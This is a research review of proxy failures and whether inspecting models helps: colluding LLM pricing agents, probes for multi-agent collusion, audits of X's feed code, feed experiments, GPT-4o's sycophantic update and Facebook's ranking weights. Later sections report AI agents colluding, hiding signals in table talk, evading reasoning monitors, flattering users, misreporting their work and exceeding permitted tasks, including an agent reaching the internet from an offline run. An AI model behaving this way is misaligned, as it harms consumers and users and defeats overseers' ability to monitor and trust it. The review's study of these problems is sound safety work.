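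Suppose an agent's reasoning links its price to its sales, its rival's price to its own, and its sales to its profit. The record shows the first two links but not the third, and also links the agent's price to its profit. Two of the four links are in both lists, so this part of the score is 0.5. Other parts check whether cause and effect run in the same direction and how many links appear in only one list. Lee and Park separately compared the intentions an agent stated, to compete or to cooperate, with its prices.

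In markets with three sellers, GPT-5's reasoning matched its behaviour best, but its prices were still above the competitive level. The most collusive model reported its cooperative intentions accurately but gave a poor account of what influenced its prices. Lee and Park conclude that monitoring models' reasoning can't be the only safeguard.

The evidence supports that conclusion better than it supports the claim in the paper's subtitle that such monitoring cannot detect collusion. If a model's reasoning accurately states a goal of keeping prices up, it gives a reader a useful warning. But an agent with honest reasoning is not necessarily competing. It can openly explain that undercutting would start a price war and then decide against it, as a human manager might. The harder problem for the reader is deciding which of these ordinary business judgements are objectionable.

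Text may be even more revealing when software writes the instructions. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (Tian, 2026) describes simulated markets in which a language model repeatedly reviewed the results and rewrote a set of guidelines shared by both sellers' agents. Total profits barely changed, but prices became steadier and each seller's profit moved closer to the monopoly level. Anyone could read the strategy in the new guidelines without looking inside a model. For example, they included keeping a stable discount relative to the other seller and avoiding identical prices. But both sellers had the same guidelines, which competing firms normally wouldn't unless they bought them from the same supplier.

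### Probes for a group of agents

Agents might also coordinate without writing anything about it. Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, address this danger by reading the activations of several agents at once. They created committees of four agents that had to choose between two options. In half the runs, they told two of the agents to agree privately on an outcome and steer the vote towards it without revealing their plan. The other runs had no colluders.

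A probe trained on these runs gives each agent a score that tends to be higher for colluding agents than for honest ones. The researchers tried five ways to judge the whole group. One subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest. Scores of 2.1, 1.7, 0.3 and 0.1 give 1.9 − 0.2 = 1.7, which suggests that two agents are behaving differently from the rest. Another measures how similar the agents' activations are, without using the scores.

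No method was best throughout. On committee subjects left out of training, the probes separated colluding groups from honest ones perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00. They also did well on a very different task, in which two blackjack players agreed on a code in advance and one then hid the card count in ordinary table talk. The best method for each of the four models tested reached an AUROC of 0.99 or 1.00, even though the probes had not been trained on blackjack. Claude Sonnet, which read the transcripts and was given examples of the committee runs, caught only 11 of the 20 colluding games.

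Results were weaker on other new tasks, such as sabotaging a code review or slanting a news story. With false alarms limited to 1% of honest runs, the best method caught 38% of the colluding ones.

In all these cases the agents had been told to collude. Rose and colleagues then studied another group's experiment, in which the agents had no such instruction. Two agents had to check each other's work, but a software fault cut their messages short, so neither could check properly, and sometimes they approved the work anyway. The researchers counted 229 of 480 rounds as collusive. The agents mentioned a collusive arrangement in only 2 of those, so a monitor that reads text would have missed nearly all of them. Three of the five probe methods did no better than chance, and the best had an AUROC of 0.73. If its readings for collusive and other rounds follow bell curves of equal width, such a probe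 catches about 22% of collusive rounds when it wrongly flags 5% of the others. Rose and colleagues aren't sure whether the agents were colluding or judging badly.

Tacit collusion on prices is closer to this last experiment than to the committees. The committee probe was trained on agents that had a secret plan, but a pricing agent that declines to undercut its rival has no such plan and may not be deceiving anyone. The committees also contained honest agents to compare with the colluders. In a market with two sellers, both may be keeping prices up, so a method that looks for a difference between them could find nothing.

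Researchers would also need labelled examples, which they could get by running the same agents in simulated markets that end with high or competitive prices. They could then train a probe to tell the two apart. The probe might learn to recognise high prices, which anyone can see, instead of the reasoning that keeps them high. It would add information to a price record only if it gave a warning before prices rose, or in a market where nobody knows the competitive price. A regulator would also need activations from competing companies' agents, since each company normally has access only to its own.

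### What competition law examines

Competition law has mostly targeted agreements between competitors. Calvano and colleagues warned that it would not cover programs that learn to keep prices high without communicating. Keppo and colleagues report that an official at the US Department of Justice has since warned of cartels that run without any human involvement. They also point out that the authorities act against what firms do and don't try to establish what managers were thinking.

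The department's case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, was about the sharing of information that could help competitors coordinate. An authority can investigate that by finding out whose data the software uses, without looking inside a model. The experiment in which one agent saw less of its rival's price history gives this approach some support, since the overcharge fell from 22% to 7%. Keppo and colleagues suggest that merger reviews should also consider whether a deal would give the same pricing objectives to sellers that used to differ.

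Telling the agents not to collude may not be enough. In Garra's simulations, a written warning lowered prices but left many above the competitive level. Expected fines that grew with the overcharge brought prices close to that level in the markets where prices had been highest, and adding another seller with random prices worked even better. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) studied a related market in which agents choose how much of each product to supply and can collude by dividing the products between them. Severe collusion occurred in half of the 90 runs without any rules. A written ban produced no reliable improvement, but a separate program that monitored the market and imposed penalties reduced the share to 5.6%. That program used public market results and did not inspect the agents' activations.

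## What have audits of recommender systems explained about their effects on society?

A social media platform's recommender system is the software that chooses which posts each user sees and in what order. Large platforms rank posts mostly by predicted engagement, such as clicks, likes, replies and viewing time. Engagement is a proxy for whether people value what they see, and critics fear that ranking by it fills feeds with posts that turn people against one another. No single figure measures a feed's effect on society, so researchers have had to combine several kinds of evidence, of which the software itself is only one.

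| Evidence | What researchers do | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code or weights | Read the ranking software | Which signals can move a post up or down | Which parts are running, and what they do to people |
| Observed feeds | Record what test accounts or volunteers see | What the system promotes | Why it does so, and whether anyone changes as a result |
| Field experiments | Give randomly chosen users a different feed | How the feed affects those users | Effects that appear only if everyone switches |
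| Platform data | Use the company's own records and tests | What happens across all users | Anything the company doesn't measure or share |

Bekavac and Mayer (2026) recount two findings about X, formerly Twitter. Twitter studied seven countries and found that its algorithm boosted mainstream right-wing politics more than the left in six of them. Other researchers set up new test accounts during the 2024 US presidential election and found a right-leaning bias in their default feeds. Neither finding explains the tilt, which could come from the posts the system considers, the reactions it rewards, or a boost for certain accounts. Company staff can sometimes find the cause, as Facebook's did with its ranking weights, but outsiders need to see the software.

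### What X's published code contains

X published much of its recommender code in 2023 and a major update in September 2025, though no law required it to. Audits rarely inspect source code. A 2025 review of 176 algorithm audits found only one that did, and it covered news apps.

Bekavac and Mayer started from the finished "For You" feed and traced each decision back to the code that produces it. They used Claude models to help search the 615,000 lines of code, then checked each claim against the code themselves. They found 13 dead-ends, where running code depended on something X had not published. They excluded code that the current product never calls, which would have added 36 missing settings to the count. Those settings were all in leftover code from 2023 and included filters against posts from "competitor" accounts.

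Each time someone opens the feed, the system gathers about 1,700 candidate posts and drops any older than 48 hours. A model then predicts the probability p of each of 15 reactions, such as a like, a reply or a repost. The post's basic score is a weighted sum:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₁₅p₁₅

The system then multiplies the score by further factors. With the default settings, a reply from someone the viewer doesn't follow keeps 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%, of its score.

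The weights determine what the feed rewards, but the code sets all 30 of them to zero, and X supplies the real values while the system runs. Messing, who analyzed the 2023 release, found weights in a related file, where a reply counted 27 times as much as a like. Suppose a calm post has a 10% chance of a like and a 0.5% chance of a reply, while a provocative post has a 3% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply. With that weighting, the provocative post scores 0.57 and the calm post 0.235. If replies and likes count equally, the calm post scores 0.105 and the provocative post 0.05. The provocative post ranks first only if a reply counts more than about 4.7 times as much as a like, so a reader who knows the formula but not the weights can't tell which post comes first.

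The same problem affects most of the questions that people outside X would like to answer:

| Topic | What the released code shows | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Paid badges | In 2023, the code multiplied the scores of accounts with a paid blue badge by 4 for their followers and by 2 for everyone else. By 2025 those boosts were gone or unused, but the badge was still an input to the ranking model | Whether the badge now raises a score, and by how much |
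| Political labels | X's language model, Grok, can label posts as left, right or neutral. No released ranking step uses the label | Whether advertising or other unpublished systems use the counts that X can log for each viewer |
| Moderation | Optional filters remove posts that Grok marks as gore, adult content, spam or violence | How Grok decides, and how often it is wrong |
| Rewarded reactions | The system predicts likes, replies, reposts and other reactions | Which reactions count most |

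The audit therefore supports claims that certain mechanisms exist or existed, most clearly the 2023 boost for paying accounts. It doesn't support any claim about how often a mechanism acts or how it affects users, and outsiders can't confirm that the published code is the code X runs. Bekavac and Mayer state these limits and present their findings on paid badges and political labels as matters for further investigation.

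Publishing Grok's instructions and weights would help an auditor, but the auditor would also need the one set of Grok labels that X stores for each post, because a language model may give a different label if it is run again.

### A newer release

In January 2026 X published a separate, rewritten version of its code. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, the new code ranks every post by predicted engagement, using a neural network adapted from Grok-1, and no longer uses hand-designed features. Bekavac and Mayer did not examine the new code, partly because X's help pages still pointed to the older version.

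According to the notes in xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026), an update on 15 May added a program for running the whole process, along with components for analysing posts, placing advertisements and finding candidates for the feed. This let outsiders run a version of the system as well as read its code. But *X just open-sourced its algorithm* (2026), a weak source because language models wrote most of it, reports that the update came with a small model and that X withheld the weights it uses in production. If that is right, outsiders can test how the parts fit together but not how X ranks real posts. The repository changed again in September.

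The rewrite makes interpretability more relevant. A reader of the 2023 code could find the boost for paying accounts written as a number, but if a network had learned the same preference from data, it would be spread across the network's weights. Finding it would take probes, steering, or comparing pairs of posts that differ only in the badge, all of which need the production model.

### Do people want what the ranking picks?

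Researchers can test whether engagement is a good proxy without seeing a recommender system's code. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers used Twitter's data interface to request the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order.

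Tweets chosen by the algorithm expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards political opponents, by 0.24. Readers felt worse about their opponents after reading them. Overall, people said they wanted to see the algorithm's tweets slightly more than the recent ones (by 0.06), but they wanted its political tweets less (by 0.18). Twitter's internal tests had found that the algorithm makes people spend more time on the platform, so it raised the proxy, time spent, while showing people political tweets they wanted less.

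Milli and colleagues tested the obvious fix, ranking by what people say they want, by simulating a feed of the ten tweets each person had rated highest. This feed was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. Survey answers are also a proxy, and ranking by them would probably have made the feed more comfortable without making people any fairer to their opponents. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets removed most of this problem. The simulation had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, so a platform with thousands might get a different result.

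### Does changing the feed change people?

The largest early tests found no detectable effect on political attitudes. During the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta to give some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023). These users spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook they also saw about 15% more political content and 69% more content from untrustworthy sources. But their political attitudes and polarization did not change detectably. Related studies with Meta, which removed reshared posts or showed people less from like-minded sources, also found no detectable effect on either.

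Later experiments did find effects. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science* the following year, reports an experiment that changed how many hostile political posts people saw on X. A language model checked political posts for eight signs of hostility, such as support for partisan violence or opposition to cooperation between the parties, and flagged posts with at least four. Flagged posts made up about a tenth of what people saw. For a week in the summer before the 2024 election, a browser extension moved these posts down in some of the 1,256 participants' feeds and added more of them to others'.

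The outcome was affective polarization, or dislike of people in the other party, which researchers often measure by asking people to rate their warmth towards the other party from 0 to 100. People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their comparison group, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Both confidence intervals nearly reached zero, but chance is a less likely explanation because the two changes went in opposite directions. The study found no significant change in reposts, likes or time on the site.

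In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a longer test with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. Five alternative rankings promoted posts that bridge political divides, challenge stereotypes or report news from credible sources. Pooled, the rankings narrowed the gap in warmth between people's own party and the other one by about 1.5 degrees, and the study's index of polarization fell by only 0.027 standard deviations. Time spent fell slightly on Facebook and Reddit and rose slightly on X. The rankings had no detectable effect on well-being, news knowledge or support for partisan violence, and people reported slightly fewer positive experiences. Only about 3,700 people answered the last survey, though Stray and colleagues found no sign that those who dropped out differed between the groups.

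X's ranking algorithm seems to affect political opinions more than partisan hostility. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 US users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Among those who had been using the chronological feed, 25.2% of those switched to the algorithmic feed said the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed. Those who were switched were also more likely to have a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky (40.9% against 33.4%). Affective polarization, or hostility toward the opposing party, didn't change. Switching the algorithm off for people who already used it changed none of these attitudes.

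### Why the findings differ

The studies disagree partly because they changed different things about the feed. Switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once. On Facebook, it added untrustworthy posts and removed whatever else the ranking had promoted, so harmful and helpful effects may have cancelled out. Piccardi and colleagues removed more than 90% of hostile posts on X and left the rest of the ranking alone. This makes an effect easier to find, but it measures the effect of hostile posts, not of X's algorithm as a whole.

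The studies also measured different outcomes. Milli and colleagues asked how people felt immediately after each tweet, and such feelings may fade. Piccardi and colleagues found changes in anger and sadness while people were scrolling but not in the survey afterwards. Dislike of the other party may also change more slowly than an opinion about a current event. This would help explain why Gauthier and colleagues found changes in views on Trump and Ukraine but none in affective polarization.

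Duration alone explains less than one might expect. The six-month study found a smaller effect than the ten-day one, though it tested different rankings and averaged its results over five of them. It also couldn't change what people saw in mobile apps.

The effect of a feed algorithm depends heavily on which feed people start with. Gauthier and colleagues found that people switched to the algorithm were more likely to follow conservative accounts, 11.7% compared with 8.0%. Those follows persisted, and these people's chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never been switched. Turning the algorithm off therefore doesn't restore the original feed, which may be why Guess and colleagues found no effect in their Facebook study. The group that Gauthier and colleagues switched off the algorithm didn't change either. It was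 about three times as large as the group switched on, so a shortage of participants doesn't explain the result. The study adjusted for age, education and similar traits, but couldn't rule out that people who choose a chronological feed differ in personality from those who don't.

All these experiments also changed the ranking for only a tiny fraction of a platform's users. Suppose a creator's hostile posts get 10,000 views each and calm posts get 6,000. Under a new ranking shown to everyone, hostile posts would get 4,000 views and calm posts would stay at 6,000. If an experiment switches only 1% of readers to the new ranking, hostile posts still get 9,940 views, and the creator has no reason to change. Calm posts get more views than hostile ones only once the new ranking reaches more than two thirds of readers. An experiment on a few thousand people is too small to change what creators post,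 so it can't measure that effect. Stray and colleagues expect a platform that adopted their rankings for everyone to see a larger fall in polarization for this reason, but nobody has tested it.

### The loop outside the model

A ranking model learns from how people reacted to earlier posts. The feed influences whom they follow and what creators find worth posting, and the next model learns from the reactions to those posts. X's release of its ranking code in January 2026 offers a small example of how creators adapt. A developer who writes as nibzard had AI agents go through the code and updated a playbook on how to post successfully, including the new weights on different reactions. Publishing a ranking system therefore helps both auditors and creators, and creators will often act on it sooner.

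A simple calculation shows how much an audit could miss. Suppose 10% of posts are hostile and a ranking multiplies the odds of seeing a hostile post, rather than a calm one, by 1.5. Then 14.3% of posts in the feed are hostile. If creators copy the mix they see, 14.3% of new posts in the next round are hostile, and the ranking raises the share again. After five rounds, 46% of new posts and 56% of posts in the ranked feed are hostile.

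An inspector finds the same multiplier of 1.5 in the model in every round. In the last round, a researcher finds a difference of 10 percentage points between the hostile shares of the ranked and chronological feeds, although the ranked feed's hostile share has risen by about 42 points since the first round. The chronological feed is no longer a neutral baseline, because it contains what creators learned to write. Milli and colleagues raise this problem about their own study and add that users' choices of whom to follow also reflect past rankings.

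Real creators don't copy a feed this faithfully, and many post about unrelated topics such as cooking. The growth could be much slower, or it could stop when readers get tired of hostility and leave. Whether the loop is trivial or serious depends on how strongly creators respond to the feed, which the experiments above don't measure and which can't be learned by studying the ranking model more closely.

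### Using inspection to choose the experiment

Inspection is still useful because it narrows down what to test. Testing every possible change to a feed would take too many users and too much time. Someone who knows which reactions a system predicts, and which parts of it can raise a post's score, can pick the few changes most likely to matter. Bekavac and Mayer argue that code can help locate the source of a risk that output audits have documented. To test the effect of the paid badge, they suggest scoring matched posts with the badge on and off.

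The code released in 2023 boosted accounts with a paid badge. That summer, the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm showed conservative posts about 20% more often than the chronological feed did. If conservative activists bought badges more often than other people, the boost could explain part of this tilt. If not, the tilt more likely came from how readers reacted to the posts. Neither the code release nor the experiment tested this, but a platform could do so in a few weeks by removing the badge signal for some users.

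Inspection could also help explain a conflict between two of the studies. Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's algorithm promoted hostile political tweets. Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts on X got more engagement than other posts, but that hostile ones got no more than moderate ones. The ranking may favour political posts in general, including hostile ones, or it may favour hostility in ways that Piccardi and colleagues' measure of engagement missed. A researcher with the model's weights could search for a feature that responds to hostility, then steer it up or down to see whether posts' scores change. The answer would affect the remedy, since reducing all political content would also reduce how much ordinary debate people see.

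The creators' response is harder to test, because the ranking has to change for a creator's whole audience. A platform could change the ranking in some countries or language communities and not in others, but creators with an international audience would respond only partly, and an election in one of the countries could distort the comparison.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives regulators and researchers some of the access they otherwise lack. Its strictest duties apply to platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms must assess and take steps to reduce the systemic risks their services create, including risks to elections, public debate, fundamental rights, health and minors. The Act lists the design of recommender systems as a factor in those risks. An independent auditor must check each platform's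 compliance at least once a year, at the platform's expense.

Platforms must also explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language. Regulators can demand an explanation of how a system works, and approved researchers can request internal data they need to study systemic risks. The Act doesn't mention source code, but Bekavac and Mayer see nothing in it that rules out requesting it. Their 13 dead-ends would make a fairly precise list of what to ask for, such as the production values of the weights and the definitions of Grok's labels.

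So far the results for X provide little information about ranking. In July 2024 the European Commission issued preliminary findings that X's blue badge misleads people into thinking X has verified an account when its owner has only paid for a subscription. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million over the badge, X's advertising archive and its failure to give researchers proper access to data. Neither decision addressed how the badge affects a post's reach. The Commission has also opened an investigation into the risks of Grok in the EU. Platforms mostly meet their transparency duties with documentation, audit reports and negotiated access for researchers. Bekavac and Mayer cite a warning by Meßmer and Degeling that, without concrete methods, such audits could become "audit-washing".

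The Act also requires these platforms to offer at least one feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user. The experiment by Gauthier and colleagues suggests this option may come too late for many people. X shows the algorithmic feed by default, and 76% of participants were already using it when the study began. Those who switched it off kept following the same accounts, and their opinions did not change.

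## Would a firm act on a warning from inside its model?

Outside auditors can't see the weights that X uses in production, but X's own engineers can. Even with full access, a company may leave a proxy gap open, because closing it usually means giving something up. Suppose a probe shows the support-desk manager how many of policy B's closures are empty. Going back to policy A would solve more tickets, but the desk would report 18% fewer closures. If clients still compare desks by closures, the manager has the same reason to leave the gap open as before the probe.

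Records of how companies decided whether to act on a warning are rare. OpenAI published an account of one such decision after a mistake, and leaked documents describe several at Facebook. None of these warnings came from inside a model, so what an internal reading would have added is a matter of judgement.

### An update that users liked

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

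OpenAI trains such updates with reinforcement learning and scores each reply with several reward signals, such as whether it is correct, safe and liked by users. This update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes related to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

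Adding a signal can make training favour a flattering reply over an honest one. Suppose, as an invented example, that the main signal scores the honest reply 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. Training on the main signal alone favours the honest reply. If the ratings are weighted more than half as heavily as the main signal, the flattering reply has the higher total score.

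OpenAI's tests of the update's behaviour generally looked good, but none of the tests it required before launch measured sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk, and the company's written principles for its models discourage flattery. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small group of users given the update with those of users on the old version. The small group seemed to like the update. But OpenAI's A/B tests rely on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so part of the evidence for releasing the model was the same kind of feedback that had just been used to train it. Any bias toward flattery in thumbs ratings would therefore affect both the training and the test.

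Some of the expert testers who try each model before launch said this one "felt" slightly off. They didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favourable numbers and released the model, a decision it later called wrong.

The release finished on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was behaving badly. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from the same week, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

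### What an internal reading could have added

The people deciding on the launch had numbers in favor of it and only testers' impressions against it. Applying a persona vector for sycophancy to the old and new versions could have backed those impressions with a number. OpenAI seems not to have wanted to keep the flattering model once it understood the problem, so better evidence before launch might well have changed the decision. But this relies on the company's own account, and by Sunday OpenAI also had the public's reaction to consider.

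But somebody has to suspect sycophancy before building a vector for it, and anyone who suspected it could have compared both versions' replies to a few hundred questions. Nobody has to suspect sycophancy to use a crosscoder, but this update combined several changes, and comparisons of internals work best on a single narrow change. A reading also wouldn't have settled how much flattery was too much. If measured flattery had risen by a fifth while users rated the model more highly, someone would still have had to decide to distrust the users' ratings.

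After the rollback, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before release and to treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. A rule like this helps because the company decides how to respond to a bad result before anyone knows how popular the model is.

### When approval rewards the harm

Users' approval is a poor check on flattery and similar behaviour. In the Anthropic-led study *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for cases where people risked ceding their judgement to the model. They define an interaction as disempowering if it makes people's beliefs less accurate, or leads them to judgements or actions that don't fit their own values.

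A transcript rarely shows what a person truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for this kind of harm. A small Claude model first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger one then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Its ratings fell within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, which is a lenient test on a four-level scale. They also searched for signs that harm had happened, such as a person regretting a message Claude had written.

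| What the person may cede | A severe case | Conversations with signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Claude confirms a delusion, such as a government plot | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The person relies on Claude to decide what is right | None found |
| Actions | The person hands over many decisions in several areas of life | 0.018% |

The most common severe rating was for the potential to severely distort beliefs, at 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Claude usually created this potential by agreeing too readily with what people already believed, and seldom by making things up. Moderate or severe cases of any kind made up about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle but under 1% of those on software, which accounted for about 40% of use. Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000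 severe cases of distorted beliefs daily.

An A/B test could easily miss a change in something so rare. About eight of 10,000 test conversations would be severe cases of this kind. A new version that doubled the rate would produce about fifteen, an increase that is hard to distinguish from chance, and the average rating would hardly change.

The ratings might even improve as the harm increases. Sharma and colleagues classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm got a larger share of thumbs-up than the average conversation, for all three kinds of harm. So did conversations in which people had adopted false beliefs. The share was well below average when there were signs, often expressions of regret, that people had acted or judged against their own values. The ratings therefore seem to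 reward this harm as long as the person hasn't noticed it.

The ratings come only from people who chose to give them, and each covers a whole conversation, so nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful reply. Developers also don't usually train on raw thumbs alone. Many train a preference model, a separate network that predicts which of two replies people would prefer, and use its scores as the reward. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write up to 32 replies to each prompt and picked the one the preference model scored highest. The share of disempowering replies barely changed. Training on this preference model's scores would probably not have made the problem much worse, but it would not have removed it.

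The share of rated conversations with potential for harm rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say why. People may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or the people giving ratings may have changed.

### Three years to change one number

Facebook's staff had a clearer warning than OpenAI's testers, and they didn't need interpretability to find the cause, because it was a number in the ranking formula. In 2017 Facebook began to count an emoji reaction, such as "love" or "angry", as worth five likes. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, used internal documents to trace what happened next:

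| Date | Value of an angry reaction, in likes | Events inside Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | An employee warns that favouring controversial posts could let in spam, abuse and clickbait |
| 2018 | 4 | Facebook cuts the value of all emoji reactions equally |
| 2019 | 4 | Data scientists find misinformation and toxic content unusually common in posts that draw angry reactions. Proposals to cut the value fail |
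| 2020 | 1.5 | Researchers find that users dislike getting angry reactions to their own posts |
| September 2020 | 0 | "Love" and "sad" go up to 2 |

The company debated the last change for more than a year before making it. Afterward, users saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and their activity on Facebook, the company's own measure of the change's downside, did not fall.

Reason (2021), a libertarian magazine, objected that this story exaggerates the role of anger, because "love" had the same weight as "angry" and people used it about 25 times as often. That is correct for the feed as a whole. Each week users clicked 63 billion likes, 11 billion "love" reactions and 429 million "angry" ones. A "love" or "angry" reaction counted as five likes, so "angry" supplied under 2% of the points from those three. But the harm was concentrated in the posts that attracted anger, and the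 weight pushed those posts up. Employees also disagreed about whether this was a fault. One argued that posts that provoke anger might be essential to protests against corrupt governments.

In 2018 Facebook made a larger change that was harder to undo. It began to rank posts by "meaningful social interactions". *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports that a like earned one point and a significant comment 30. One BuzzFeed post about white people's supposed failings drew 16,000 comments, many of them arguments about race. If all of those comments counted as significant, they earned as many points as 480,000 likes.

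Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company made the change because talking with friends was better for people than passively watching videos. The company was also worried that users were commenting and posting less. The change slowed the decline in comments and mostly increased the number of daily users. But when data scientists surveyed users in the summer of 2018, many said the quality of their feeds had got worse. Publishers and political parties then told staff that the new ranking rewarded attacks.

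In 2019 a Facebook data scientist proposed limiting posts that spread through long chains of resharing. A similar fix reduced false content in tests on health and civic topics, and Facebook adopted it for those topics in spring 2020. When the team proposed extending it, Zuckerberg was open to a test but, according to an employee's memo, would not launch the extension "if there was a material tradeoff" with the interaction score. Nearly a year and a half later, Facebook announced that it was gradually expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts.

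Under Zuckerberg's condition, a repair to the proxy could be ruled out because it lowered the proxy. Reading the model's internals would not have changed that, though it could have helped to find a repair that met the condition. The repair also has to work in the software that carries it out. Facebook could halve the score of a post it judged harmful, which was enough for an average post with a few hundred points, but some posts scored as high as a billion and stayed at the top of the feed even after halving.

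Facebook's spokesman said that partisan divisions had been growing long before the platform existed, and the feed experiments described earlier found at most modest effects on attitudes. The company may therefore have been slow to fix a harm that was smaller than its critics believed.

### A model held back before release

In September 2026 OpenAI acted on its own internal tests and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in those tests the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, sometimes misreporting what it had done, and tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to do. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between persistence and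 the risk of unauthorised actions, because the model had become less "lazy" about difficult tasks.

OpenAI had promised in 2025 to treat certain problems, including deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch, so the decision is some evidence that firms can keep such promises. It also came during intense competition with Anthropic.

The upgrade was delayed only briefly. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, between two and seven weeks after its predecessor's planned October release. OpenAI had other products to sell in the meantime. Its list of releases includes GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September, the day after news of the decision. OpenAI described this cheaper model as having "near-Astra intelligence".

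The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on the new models. The models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". So OpenAI released a model with a weakness of the same general kind as the one that stopped GPT-6.1. The comparison is with GPT-6, so it doesn't show how much OpenAI improved on the shelved version. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. If this continues, behavioural tests will miss more, and activation readings will become more useful for the first step, detecting a problem.

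OpenAI responded as it did in large part because the danger was acute and easy to trace to one model. During a separate training run on 20 September, an agent that was supposed to work offline reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that a monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then paused other work with its most capable models, and according to Bloomberg resumed training only after cutting off the models' internet access. By then its models had been involved in several security incidents, and the company was under public scrutiny.

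Yet the flattering version of GPT-4o posed no comparable danger to most users, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The cause was a single, identifiable update, and people noticed the change at once. Commercial interest also favoured action in both cases, because customers don't want an agent that misreports its work, and flattery became embarrassing once it was obvious. At Facebook, by contrast, the harm built up through thousands of publishers and parties, and fixing it threatened the metric that managers were watching. A slow loss of control would look more like Facebook's situation, though we can't separate the effects of danger, publicity and commercial interest from so few cases.

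### When going back gets harder

OpenAI could undo the GPT-4o update in a day because the old version was still available and people had used the new one for only a few days. Christiano expects reversal to become harder as more people come to depend on a system. Facebook's documents show an early stage of this, with political parties adapting to its new ranking. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the ranking had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties told Facebook's researchers that they tried not to attack opponents so harshly, but "you use what works".

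Dependence doesn't always protect a system from change, though. The 2018 ranking change cut traffic to the local news site Topix by 53%. Topix had relied on Facebook for most of its readers but had no power to stop the change. Facebook's own dependence on engagement delayed the later repairs. Christiano's argument is therefore strongest where the people who depend on a system also pay for it or can vote out whoever changes it.

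Users of AI assistants may come to depend on them. In conversations where people relied on Claude moderately or severely, about a quarter had no other working support, and some were distressed about message limits or losing a conversation. If a company discovered after two years that its assistant encouraged such reliance, switching it off would hurt the people it meant to protect, and many of them would probably object to a less agreeable version.

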